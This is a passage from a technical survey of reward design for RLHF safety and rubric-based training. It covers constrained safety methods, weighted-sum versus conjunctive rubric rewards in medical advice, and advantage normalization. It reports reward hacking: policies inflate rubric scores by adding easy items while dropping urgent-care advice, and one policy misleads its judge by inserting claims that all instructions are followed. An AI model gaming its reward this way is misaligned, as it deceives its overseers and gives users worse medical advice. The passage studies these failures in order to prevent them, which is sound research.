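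In experiments with Mistral-7B, the bi-factorial method produced harmless responses to 95.2% of prompts that invited harmful ones, compared with 39.7% for DPO on a simple mix of helpfulness and safety data. But reordering may explain little of that gap, because IPO, which also trains toward fixed targets but doesn't reorder pairs, reached 89.8% on the same mix. Without the shift α or equal numbers of helpfulness and safety examples in each batch, the bi-factorial method reached 88.8%. That version scored higher than IPO on helpfulness, with 15.6 against 13.2 on AlpacaEval. The team did not test for over-refusal.

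### Testing the policy before release

Even a policy trained under an average limit may not meet it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside for a final test. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit:

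$$\hat{E}[c] + K\,\hat{S}[c] \le d$$

Here Ê and Ŝ are the average and standard deviation of the cost in a sample, and K grows with the confidence the developer wants. The policy then answers the prompts set aside, and a standard statistical formula gives an upper bound on the policy's true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

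In the car example, suppose the developer has 400 test prompts and wants 90% confidence that the average cost is at most 0.4. The mixture of one third A and two thirds C has a standard deviation of 0.28, so its measured average must be at least about 0.02 below the limit. Its true average is exactly at the limit, so it would pass only about one time in ten. A policy with a true average of about 0.36 would pass about nine times in ten, and its helpfulness would be 0.71 instead of 0.73. With enough test prompts, requiring confidence about an average therefore reduces helpfulness only slightly.

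A model can meet a limit on average cost with high confidence and still produce rare disasters. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a catastrophic response, a test with 4,000 prompts will miss it about two times in three. The formula also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a few extreme costs dominate. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative without that assumption for costs with known bounds, but it would make the required margin in the example about three times as wide.

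The guarantee also holds only for a single test. If a developer retrained and retested ten borderline policies, each with a 10% chance of wrongly passing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, every policy passed the test and was within the limit on a larger set of prompts. If the true failure rate had been 10%, there would have been only a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials. But since the test never rejected a policy, the trials give little evidence of how well it catches bad ones. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 46 to 29 for harmlessness and by 55 to 30 for helpfulness.

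The test certifies the average learned cost on prompts like those in the sample. It does not certify the amount of actual harm, and neither do the theorems behind the other methods, which all assume that the cost scores or safety labels are correct. HC-RLHF's limit is especially hard to interpret because the team trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't correspond to any particular share of safe responses. Chittepu and colleagues also note that the guarantee can weaken if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

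The same problems affect LARA, which calculates a multiplier from a small set of prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in that multiplier, but it is too loose to use. Even with all scores between −1 and 1, multipliers up to 1 and β = 1, reducing one term of the bound to 0.1 would take about 240 million sampled responses per prompt. The theory also describes an ideal policy over complete responses. Choosing the best of several responses approximates that policy, but the team acknowledges that steering the model word by word is only a heuristic.

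The calculated multiplier worked as intended on the learned scores. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance overall. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the best-of-several responses, its harmlessness ratings differed little between a multiplier of 0, the calculated value of 0.6 and a value of 2. The team attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. The learned cost may also have measured differences that matter little to anyone else, in which case a policy could meet its limit without doing noticeably less harm.

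## How policies exploit additive rewards, and what joint criteria change

Under a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. This does little damage when the criteria matter equally. It becomes reward hacking when a policy learns to skip the criterion that matters most and earn points from the others. Long rubrics make this easy because they mix a few hard requirements with many that a policy can meet by adding a sentence.

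### What each criterion pays

Suppose a policy's responses meet criterion i with probability pᵢ, and the weights add up to W. The average reward under a weighted sum is then Σwᵢpᵢ/W. Under an all-or-nothing reward with independent criteria, it is the product of the probabilities. A criterion's rate of pay is the increase in average reward per unit increase in its probability:

$$\frac{\partial E[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E[R_{\text{all}}]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

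With a summed reward, making a criterion more likely to be met raises the expected reward at a fixed rate, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the response gets right. With an all-or-nothing reward, that rate equals the probability that all the other criteria are met, provided the criteria are independent. Even when they aren't, improving on one criterion raises the reward only in responses that meet all the others.

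Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and the rubric has five equally weighted criteria. One requires correct advice on when to seek urgent care, which the policy gives 20% of the time. The other four require simple reminders, such as offering fluids, and the policy includes each half the time.

| | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.44 | 0.0125 |
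| Rate for urgent-care advice | 0.20 | 0.0625 |
| Rate for each reminder | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Average reward once every response has all four reminders | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Rate for urgent-care advice at that point | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Under the sum, the policy can raise its score from 0.44 to 0.84 without improving its urgent-care advice. If it stopped giving correct advice, it would lose only 0.04, which it could recover by including one of the reminders 70% of the time instead of 50%. The sum rewards both kinds of improvement equally, but the reminders are much easier to learn, so the policy will probably learn them first.

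Under the all-or-nothing reward, the policy always gains the most by improving on the criterion it meets least often. At the start, a one-point increase in the percentage of responses with urgent-care advice adds 2.5 times as much expected reward as the same increase for reminders. Once the policy always includes reminders, it adds five times as much. The drawback is that only one response in 80 receives any reward at first.

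In practice, criteria with equal weights don't add exactly equal amounts to the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that meeting a criterion raises the average reward by its weight times the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and for those that don't. If a judge passes 90% of the responses that meet a criterion and 40% of those that don't, meeting the criterion adds half its weight on average. When Mistral-7B was the judge, this gap averaged 0.71 for pass/fail marks and varied widely between criteria. Equalizing the gaps made the ranking of responses worse in five of six tests, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in the judge's scores.

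### A policy that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looked for compensation in medical advice. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 steps on medical questions whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

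The figures for the trained policies are averages over three training runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
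| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Responses grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these required avoiding an emergency referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The policy trained with ProRubric, the team's own method, replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

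The decline also appears without the physicians' criteria. Two judges compared the responses without seeing any rubric, and both chose the original model's responses more often than those of the model trained on the sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

Length seems to be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. Halving the response limit made responses 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either, even though the team tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. In the fever example, the four reminders would still make up 57% of the reward if urgent-care advice had triple weight.

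Requiring all the criteria in a group to be met at once, without changing their wording, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The lowest of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, above the 28.4 of the highest of the three plain-sum runs, so the improvement is probably not due to one unusual run.

A strong KL penalty also limited the loss of appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning. With β at 0.04, the summed reward gave appropriateness of 49.3 and coverage of only 28.4. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, ProRubric reached similar appropriateness, 48.0, and coverage of 30.5. Grouping therefore allowed slightly more learning for about the same loss.

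### Groups with failure clauses

ProRubric divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. If group k has a total weight of Wₖ, and mᵢ is the pass mark for criterion i, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} m_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Each criterion's rate is its group's share of the weight times the probability that the group's other criteria are met. Before training, a language model rewrites each group as a short description. During training, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole description, so the "and" is part of the judge's instructions and isn't calculated from separate verdicts. The same is true of the version that keeps the original wording.

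Each description ends with a failure clause, which lists conditions that make a response fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The clause is meant to cover faults that the original checklist left out, such as delaying urgent care or recommending an unnecessary high-risk test.

In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs was worth 10, or 4% of the reward, and mentioning whiplash was worth 7, or 3%. ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20).

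A response that fails to recognize the emergency now loses 25% of the reward, much more than it did for missing a single criterion. But it still earns 75% if it does everything else right, because the groups can compensate for one another. Within a group, every criterion counts equally, even if some matter more. The emergency group fails whether the response fails to recommend urgent evaluation or only leaves out the advice to avoid eating and drinking.

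The team tested the incentives before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
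| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were summed, a response could omit its most important advice, name one extra item and still score higher. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming extra items, while the failure clauses probably account for most of the penalty for unnecessary tests. A developer could run this kind of inexpensive check on any reward function before paying for a training run.

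However, grouping did not increase the reward lost by deleting the key advice. The formula for the rates suggests that this is because a criterion in a group earns nothing unless the rest of the group is met, and the original model's answers probably failed many groups already. A conjunction discourages deleting essential advice only in responses that meet the group's other criteria.

The evidence that failure clauses improve the trained policy is also weak. Removing most of them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.7 across ProRubric's runs.

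### Is "and" the part that matters?

Several results in the same study suggest that strict conjunction isn't essential. Giving each group partial credit on a four-level scale worked about as well as pass or fail. Showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single score from 1 to 10 also matched ProRubric, as did merging all the criteria into one group. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, using the single score as the reward gave a result of 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum.

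The small differences between these alternatives depend on the scorer. With GPT-5.6-luna scoring, the original wording in groups got 22.4, the overall score 21.6 and ProRubric 20.3. The sum was again far behind at 14.4, and the original model was again ahead of all of them at 33.7. In the successful rewards, the judge never scores each criterion separately for a formula to add up.

An overall score leaves the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other, which helped in the editing test. The score fell by 4.5 points when the team added a needless high-risk medical test, even though the checklist didn't forbid one and the method had no failure clauses. The judge evidently applied some medical judgment of its own.

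Gunjal and colleagues had already obtained their best results with overall scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) repeated the comparison on a medical model and also measured answer length. After 200 steps, the model trained on the sum scored higher on HealthBench Professional, 68.3 to 64.1, but its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, the model trained on the overall score did better, 53.5 to 44.6. On HealthBench Hard, the adjusted scores were 31.9 with the overall score and 3.8 with the sum. The report suggests that an overall score stops rising when meeting extra criteria no longer changes the judge's impression, while a sum rises with every criterion met.

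*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues against overall verdicts because they dilute the training signal. If a judge compares two responses on 30 equally important criteria at once, a difference on any one of them hardly affects the verdict, and the policy gets no information about which criterion decided it. The paper's informal analysis puts the dilution at about 1/K² for a rubric with K criteria. The concern is reasonable when a developer needs the policy to learn a particular requirement, but overall scores still did well in the medical experiments.

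Aggregation seems to matter less when nobody is training against the score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's marks fixed and changed only how it weighted and combined them. None of the changes consistently improved the evaluation, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. But it compared ways of averaging, not conjunctions. A sum can also rank ordinary responses well and still fail after hundreds of steps of training a policy to raise it.

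ProRubric did not solve the problem it was designed for. Every medical policy trained on rubric rewards scored lower on appropriateness than the original model. Grouping mainly slowed the decline. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps with the summed reward. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at that point and fell to 35.3 by the end.

The team describes this as a trade-off, since the original model's cautious answers left out much of what users needed, but it can be avoided. Ordinary supervised training on example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered scores on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered them by almost nothing.

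The benefit of grouping also varied by subject. To compare subjects, the team used four general criteria, such as whether a response deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. The table shows how training changed the scores:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

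In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered only 2.6 points, and an overall score recovered at most 3.2. Science criteria often require a derivation, so naming an item doesn't satisfy them, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for still raised the reward by 10.8 points. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. It is unclear why writing improved even under the sum.

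### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Several months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and attributed it to the rubrics' contents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on weighted sums of medical and scientific criteria, with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models then checked the results.

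The weak judge caused part of the problem. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The reversal persisted even with the strong judge. The panel preferred the policy trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

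Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91 on the same kind of scale. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that mostly specify what to include. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated.

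The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. They trained each configuration once and never varied the rubrics' balance or the aggregation rule. They found milder effects on HealthBench, whose rubrics contain more criteria about faults, but they tested the same policies there, so HealthBench's rubrics couldn't have influenced the training.

An experiment in the ProRubric paper supports both explanations. It added one fixed criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria had. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. The gains from the two changes therefore mostly added together, but the result was still 11 points below the original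 model. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra criterion, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The paper left it out of its method for that reason.

Adding useful negative criteria may be harder than this result suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspected that a language model writing pitfalls in advance can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair defects in rubrics before training.

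*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the sum but removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on a fixed template. But if the weights are equal and the selection always has the same size, the average reward is the same as under the full sum, so meeting an easy criterion still adds as much reward as meeting a hard one.

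### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria should count only if another one is met. For example, citing evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the response gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of these dependencies to reduce the credit or penalty for a criterion when the one it depends on is probably not met.

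Their method, GEAR, starts with the judge's estimate pᵢ that criterion i holds and multiplies it by a factor for each condition j:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here qⱼ is the adjusted probability that condition j holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it fails. The team set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted values.

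Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for citing evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite for evidence, the credit for evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.25. Each unit of improvement in accuracy then raises the reward by the weight on accuracy plus 0.72 times the weight on evidence. Unlike a conjunction, the graph still gives credit for accuracy to an accurate response that cites no evidence.

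Lv and colleagues trained two models and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Graph with hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR (graded reductions) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the plain sum, perhaps because they removed deserved credit whenever the judge was wrong or unsure about a condition. Writing the conditions into the criteria while keeping the same aggregation rule gave about half of GEAR's improvement, so clearer criteria and a better aggregation rule both seem to help.

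The benchmarks use rubrics or similar criteria, and the medical experiments above show how misleading such scores can be. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred GEAR's responses to those of the policy trained on the sum 73% of the time, excluding ties. But they were judging how well the responses fit the rubric, not whether the advice was correct or useful. GEAR also can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out.

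### What joint criteria leave open

A conjunctive reward has the same limitation. If its criteria don't mention false claims or padding, a response can contain both and still earn the full reward. He et al. had to add two criteria to their all-or-nothing reward after the policy began to mislead the judge by inserting claims such as "all instructions are followed" into its responses.

A conjunction can even encourage padding, because a response that omits one minor item may lose the credit for a whole group. ProRubric's responses still averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times as long as the original model's. In one test, appending relevant but unrequested material to 35 medical answers raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8, presumably because the additions completed some groups. The sample is small, but the result suggests that joint criteria stop rewarding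 isolated mentions without discouraging long answers.

Joint criteria with pass/fail marks also leave room for responses that barely pass, like the vague answer about environmental conservation in Meta's WaltzRL experiment.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a gate with graded scores. A response gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum of its scores. A response that passes the gate can therefore still raise its reward by improving on a partly met criterion, but it can also leave one essential criterion partly met and make up the difference with optional ones.

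Judges may also pass a joint criterion when the response has met only part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 53,000 cases in which their training judges had given credit that the whole panel rejected. The most common mistake, at 33%, was to accept a response that met only one of two required conditions. This mistake made up a similar share of the errors by weak and strong judges, although the strong one made far fewer errors overall. Rewriting 30 short criteria as four long ones creates many more opportunities for this mistake. A developer could instead have the judge mark each criterion separately and use a program to check that all of them passed.

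## When a reward gives the model nothing to learn from

Checking every criterion strictly can make an all-or-nothing reward very hard to earn. If all the responses to a prompt fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. The group-relative algorithm subtracts the average from each reward, so every advantage is 0. The same happens when every response passes and all the rewards are 1. Either way, the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy, and only the KL penalty acts on it.

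A single success changes this. If one response in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

### How often every response fails

If the criteria are independent, the probability P that a response passes all of them is the product of the separate pass rates. The probability that a group of G responses is uninformative is then

$$(1-P)^G + P^G$$

The first term covers groups in which every response fails, and the second covers groups in which every response passes. With eight responses per prompt, the figures are:

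| Criteria | Pass rate for each | Joint success | All eight fail | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | under 0.01% | 44% |
| 10 | 80% | 10.7% | 40% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.2% | under 0.01% |

Sparse rewards therefore come from having many criteria or hard ones. A two-part test of helpfulness and harmlessness need not produce sparse rewards if the policy already passes each part fairly often. If it passes each part 95% of the time, nearly half the groups are uninformative, but only because the policy has little left to learn.

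The two parts may not be independent, though. Suppose a policy responds to the question about keyless cars with the full answer (A) 49% of the time, the flat refusal (B) 49% of the time and the general answer (C) 2% of the time. With cutoffs of 0.5, 51% of responses pass on helpfulness and 51% pass on safety. If the two were independent, 26% of responses would pass both. But only C passes both, so the true rate is 2%, and all eight responses fail 85% of the time.

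Differences between prompts also make the problem worse than the average pass rate suggests. If a policy always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the other half, its average pass rate is 50% and every group is uninformative. Putting 50% into the formula would give a share of uninformative groups below 1%.

In medical training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a question's criteria into one pass/fail description. About two thirds of the groups of eight responses then had identical rewards in all three training runs, which implies a success rate of about 5% if every prompt had the same rate. Coverage averaged 33.5, compared with 35.0 for the usual version of ProRubric, while appropriateness was practically the same. The gap in coverage is about as large as the usual variation between runs, so having nothing to learn from in most of the groups did little measurable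 damage.

Sparse rewards can also stop learning completely. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a model answered open-ended questions and earned the task reward only if its answer matched the reference exactly. With four responses per question, the task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. The model could still earn up to 0.2 for correct formatting, so the failure could be hard to see in the total reward. When the task reward instead gave credit for words shared with the reference, it already averaged 0.23 at step 5. Exact matching was also a poor test because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

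Even the informative groups contain few successes. *HPO* (2026) shows that when success is rare, responses with negative advantages outnumber those with positive ones, so the policy is trained on more examples of what to avoid than of what to do. With ten criteria, each met 80% of the time, the paper's formulas give more than four failures for each success in these groups.

### What a sum hides

A sum is less likely to give every response the same reward, but it can hide how much better one response is than another. *GDPO* illustrates this with groups of two responses, each scored on two pass/fail tests. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups. (The paper uses a slightly different standard deviation and gets −0.71 and +0.71.) Training therefore reinforces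 the response that passes both tests only as strongly as the one that passes a single test.

NVIDIA's solution is the separate normalization described earlier, which gives response i an advantage of

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here r_{k,i} is the score of response i on reward k, and w_k is the weight on that reward. A reward that is the same for both responses contributes 0 to each, and one that differs contributes −1 to the lower-scoring response and +1 to the higher. The group with totals of 0 and 1 still gets −1 and +1, but the group with totals of 0 and 2 now gets −2 and +2. NVIDIA then normalizes these sums across the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

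The method recovers less information than the paper states. In another of its examples, the first two responses pass only one test and the third passes only the other, so each has a total reward of 1. With equal weights, normalizing the tests separately still gives all three responses an advantage of zero, although the paper says the advantages are nonzero. The first test contributes +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second contributes −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41.

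The same cancellation can happen with the car question. If all eight responses are either full answers or flat refusals, each passes exactly one of the two tests. The plain sum, NVIDIA's method and the all-or-nothing reward then all produce advantages of zero. None of them can reinforce a response like C until the policy produces one.

### NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment

NVIDIA trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as a search function. Training used four responses per question and two rewards. One reward was 1 for output in the required format and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the model picked the right tools and filled in their parameters correctly. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill, averaged over five training runs.

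| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, ordinary normalization | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, no division by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, each reward normalized separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, ordinary normalization | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, each reward normalized separately | 40.9% | 82.2% |

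In the third row, NVIDIA subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation. This method also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, yet the model never learned the format, which NVIDIA attributes to unstable training. The ranges of the two rewards may also have contributed. Without the division, responses that differ only in format have advantages below 1, while differences in tool use can produce advantages of up to 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes updates similar in size for both kinds of group.

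Separate normalization did better than ordinary normalization on every measure, though only slightly with the larger model. The experiment doesn't show that the extra information was responsible. The tool-use reward had six times the range of the format reward, so normalizing each one separately also gave the format reward more influence. A plain sum with a larger weight on format might have had the same effect, but NVIDIA didn't report one.

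The difference was larger when Ye and colleagues trained a model to write image captions. When they normalized each reward separately, the model's score for correct and complete captions rose from 43.3 to 52.0. When they added the three rewards together before normalizing, the score fell to 38.0, and the model's scores on two other caption benchmarks were also lower than before training.

### Does separate normalization restore compensation?

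Separate normalization still lets success on one goal make up for failure on another, because the algorithm adds the advantages together. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls it "a form of implicit reward weighting". The implied weights depend on which other responses the policy samples.

Suppose a group of eight contains one helpful but unsafe response, four safe but unhelpful ones, and three that are neither. Every response fails an all-or-nothing test, so that reward gives no update. The other rules give these advantages, with equal weights and before any normalization across the batch:

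| Response | Plain sum | Rewards normalized separately | Safety-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but unsafe | +0.77 | +1.65 | +0.20 |
| Safe but unhelpful | +0.77 | +0.62 | +0.89 |
| Neither | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.26 |

Separate normalization encourages the helpful but unsafe response most. That response gains 2.65 for being the only helpful one of the eight, and loses only 1 for being unsafe because three others are unsafe too.

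The last column uses a rule from Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. The developer names a primary goal. If a response's advantages on the two goals have the same sign, the rule adds them. If the signs conflict, the combined advantage is

$$A = A_{\text{primary}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{other}}|}{|A_{\text{primary}}|}\right)\right]$$

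where α is the weight on the other goal. The bracket is always between 0 and 1, so the other goal can shrink the primary advantage but never reverse it. In the example, the unsafe response gets −0.01. The algorithm then subtracts the group average, which is lower still, and the final advantage is +0.20. The guarantee therefore covers only the ranking. Safe responses stay above unsafe ones, but training can still make an unsafe response more likely.

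Yuan and colleagues tested the rule on math problems with a length limit, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Across six tests, the rule's accuracy averaged 59.9%, compared with 50.9% for NVIDIA's method and 51.0% for the plain sum, and more responses stayed within the limit. Some of the tests had very few problems, but the rule also led NVIDIA's method by 4.6 points on the larger MATH-500 test. NVIDIA's own results were more favorable to separate normalization, which did no better than the plain sum here.

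A stricter solution is to override the advantage. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, normalizes each performance reward separately but gives any interaction that violates the safety rule a fixed negative advantage, so good performance can't offset the violation. A group in which every attempt is unsafe therefore still produces an update, although the update only discourages those attempts.

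*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out responses whose advantages on different goals conflict. It reports better results than NVIDIA's method on tool use and on helpfulness and safety. In the example above, the strict version of its filter would remove the helpful but unsafe response and the four refusals. Only the three worst responses would remain, so the policy would again learn only what to avoid.

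### Getting the first successes

The simplest remedy is to sample more responses per prompt. With ten criteria, each met 80% of the time, increasing the group from 8 responses to 16 reduces the share of groups in which every response fails from 40% to 16%, and increasing it to 32 reduces the share to 3%. At 50% per criterion, a developer would need about 700 responses for an even chance of at least one success. Sampling more responses adds substantially to the computation needed for training because generating them already takes most of it. In one training run in *Rubrics to Tokens*, generation accounted for 77% of the GPU time.

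Another common method, DAPO, discards groups in which every response passes or every response fails and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups stable, but it doesn't make success more likely. With ten criteria, each met 80% of the time, the developer has to sample about 1.7 groups for each one kept. At 50%, the figure is about 128. The method also drops every prompt on which the policy always fails, and in safety training those may be the most important ones.

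Separate rewards let a developer keep more groups. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains a model to judge the safety of AI agents, keeps any group whose responses differ on at least one reward. The model can learn from such a group even if no response succeeds on every reward, but this brings back the trade-offs of adding rewards together.

Supervised training on good examples can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. If it raises the pass rate on each of ten criteria from 50% to 80%, the share of groups in which every response fails drops from 99% to 40%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide based on small training runs, recommends starting this way and adding partial credit only if the reward stays at zero. *AgentDoG 1.5* also begins with supervised training, but neither source isolates its effect on sparse rewards.

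The examples need to show responses that are both helpful and safe, such as C for the car question. More examples of refusals would raise the pass rate on safety without making C more likely. Supervised examples can make a model refuse more benign requests, as they did in the AUDITPLAN experiment.

A developer can also make the test harder in stages. *Rubric Curriculum RL* introduces criteria one at a time, giving half the total weight to the newest criterion and dividing the rest equally among the earlier ones. *RuCL* (2026) emphasizes easy criteria first and gradually increases the weight on hard ones, on the assumption that a model needs the easy skills to learn the hard ones. Both methods use weighted sums, so they don't show how well a staged all-or-nothing reward would work.

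This is less of a problem, however, when the policy has already learned most of the criteria. Suppose it meets each of nine criteria 95% of the time, and the developer adds a tenth that it meets half the time. A response then meets all ten 32% of the time, and all eight responses fail only 5% of the time. If the policy met each of the ten criteria half the time, all eight would fail 99% of the time.

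Raising cutoffs gradually works similarly, but it matters which cutoff starts low. A low helpfulness cutoff at the start lets a policy earn rewards for clumsy compromises such as D, and the developer can raise it later. With a safety cutoff of 0.2, A would also earn a reward, so the policy would learn early in training to give thieves detailed instructions.

### Credit for part of a response

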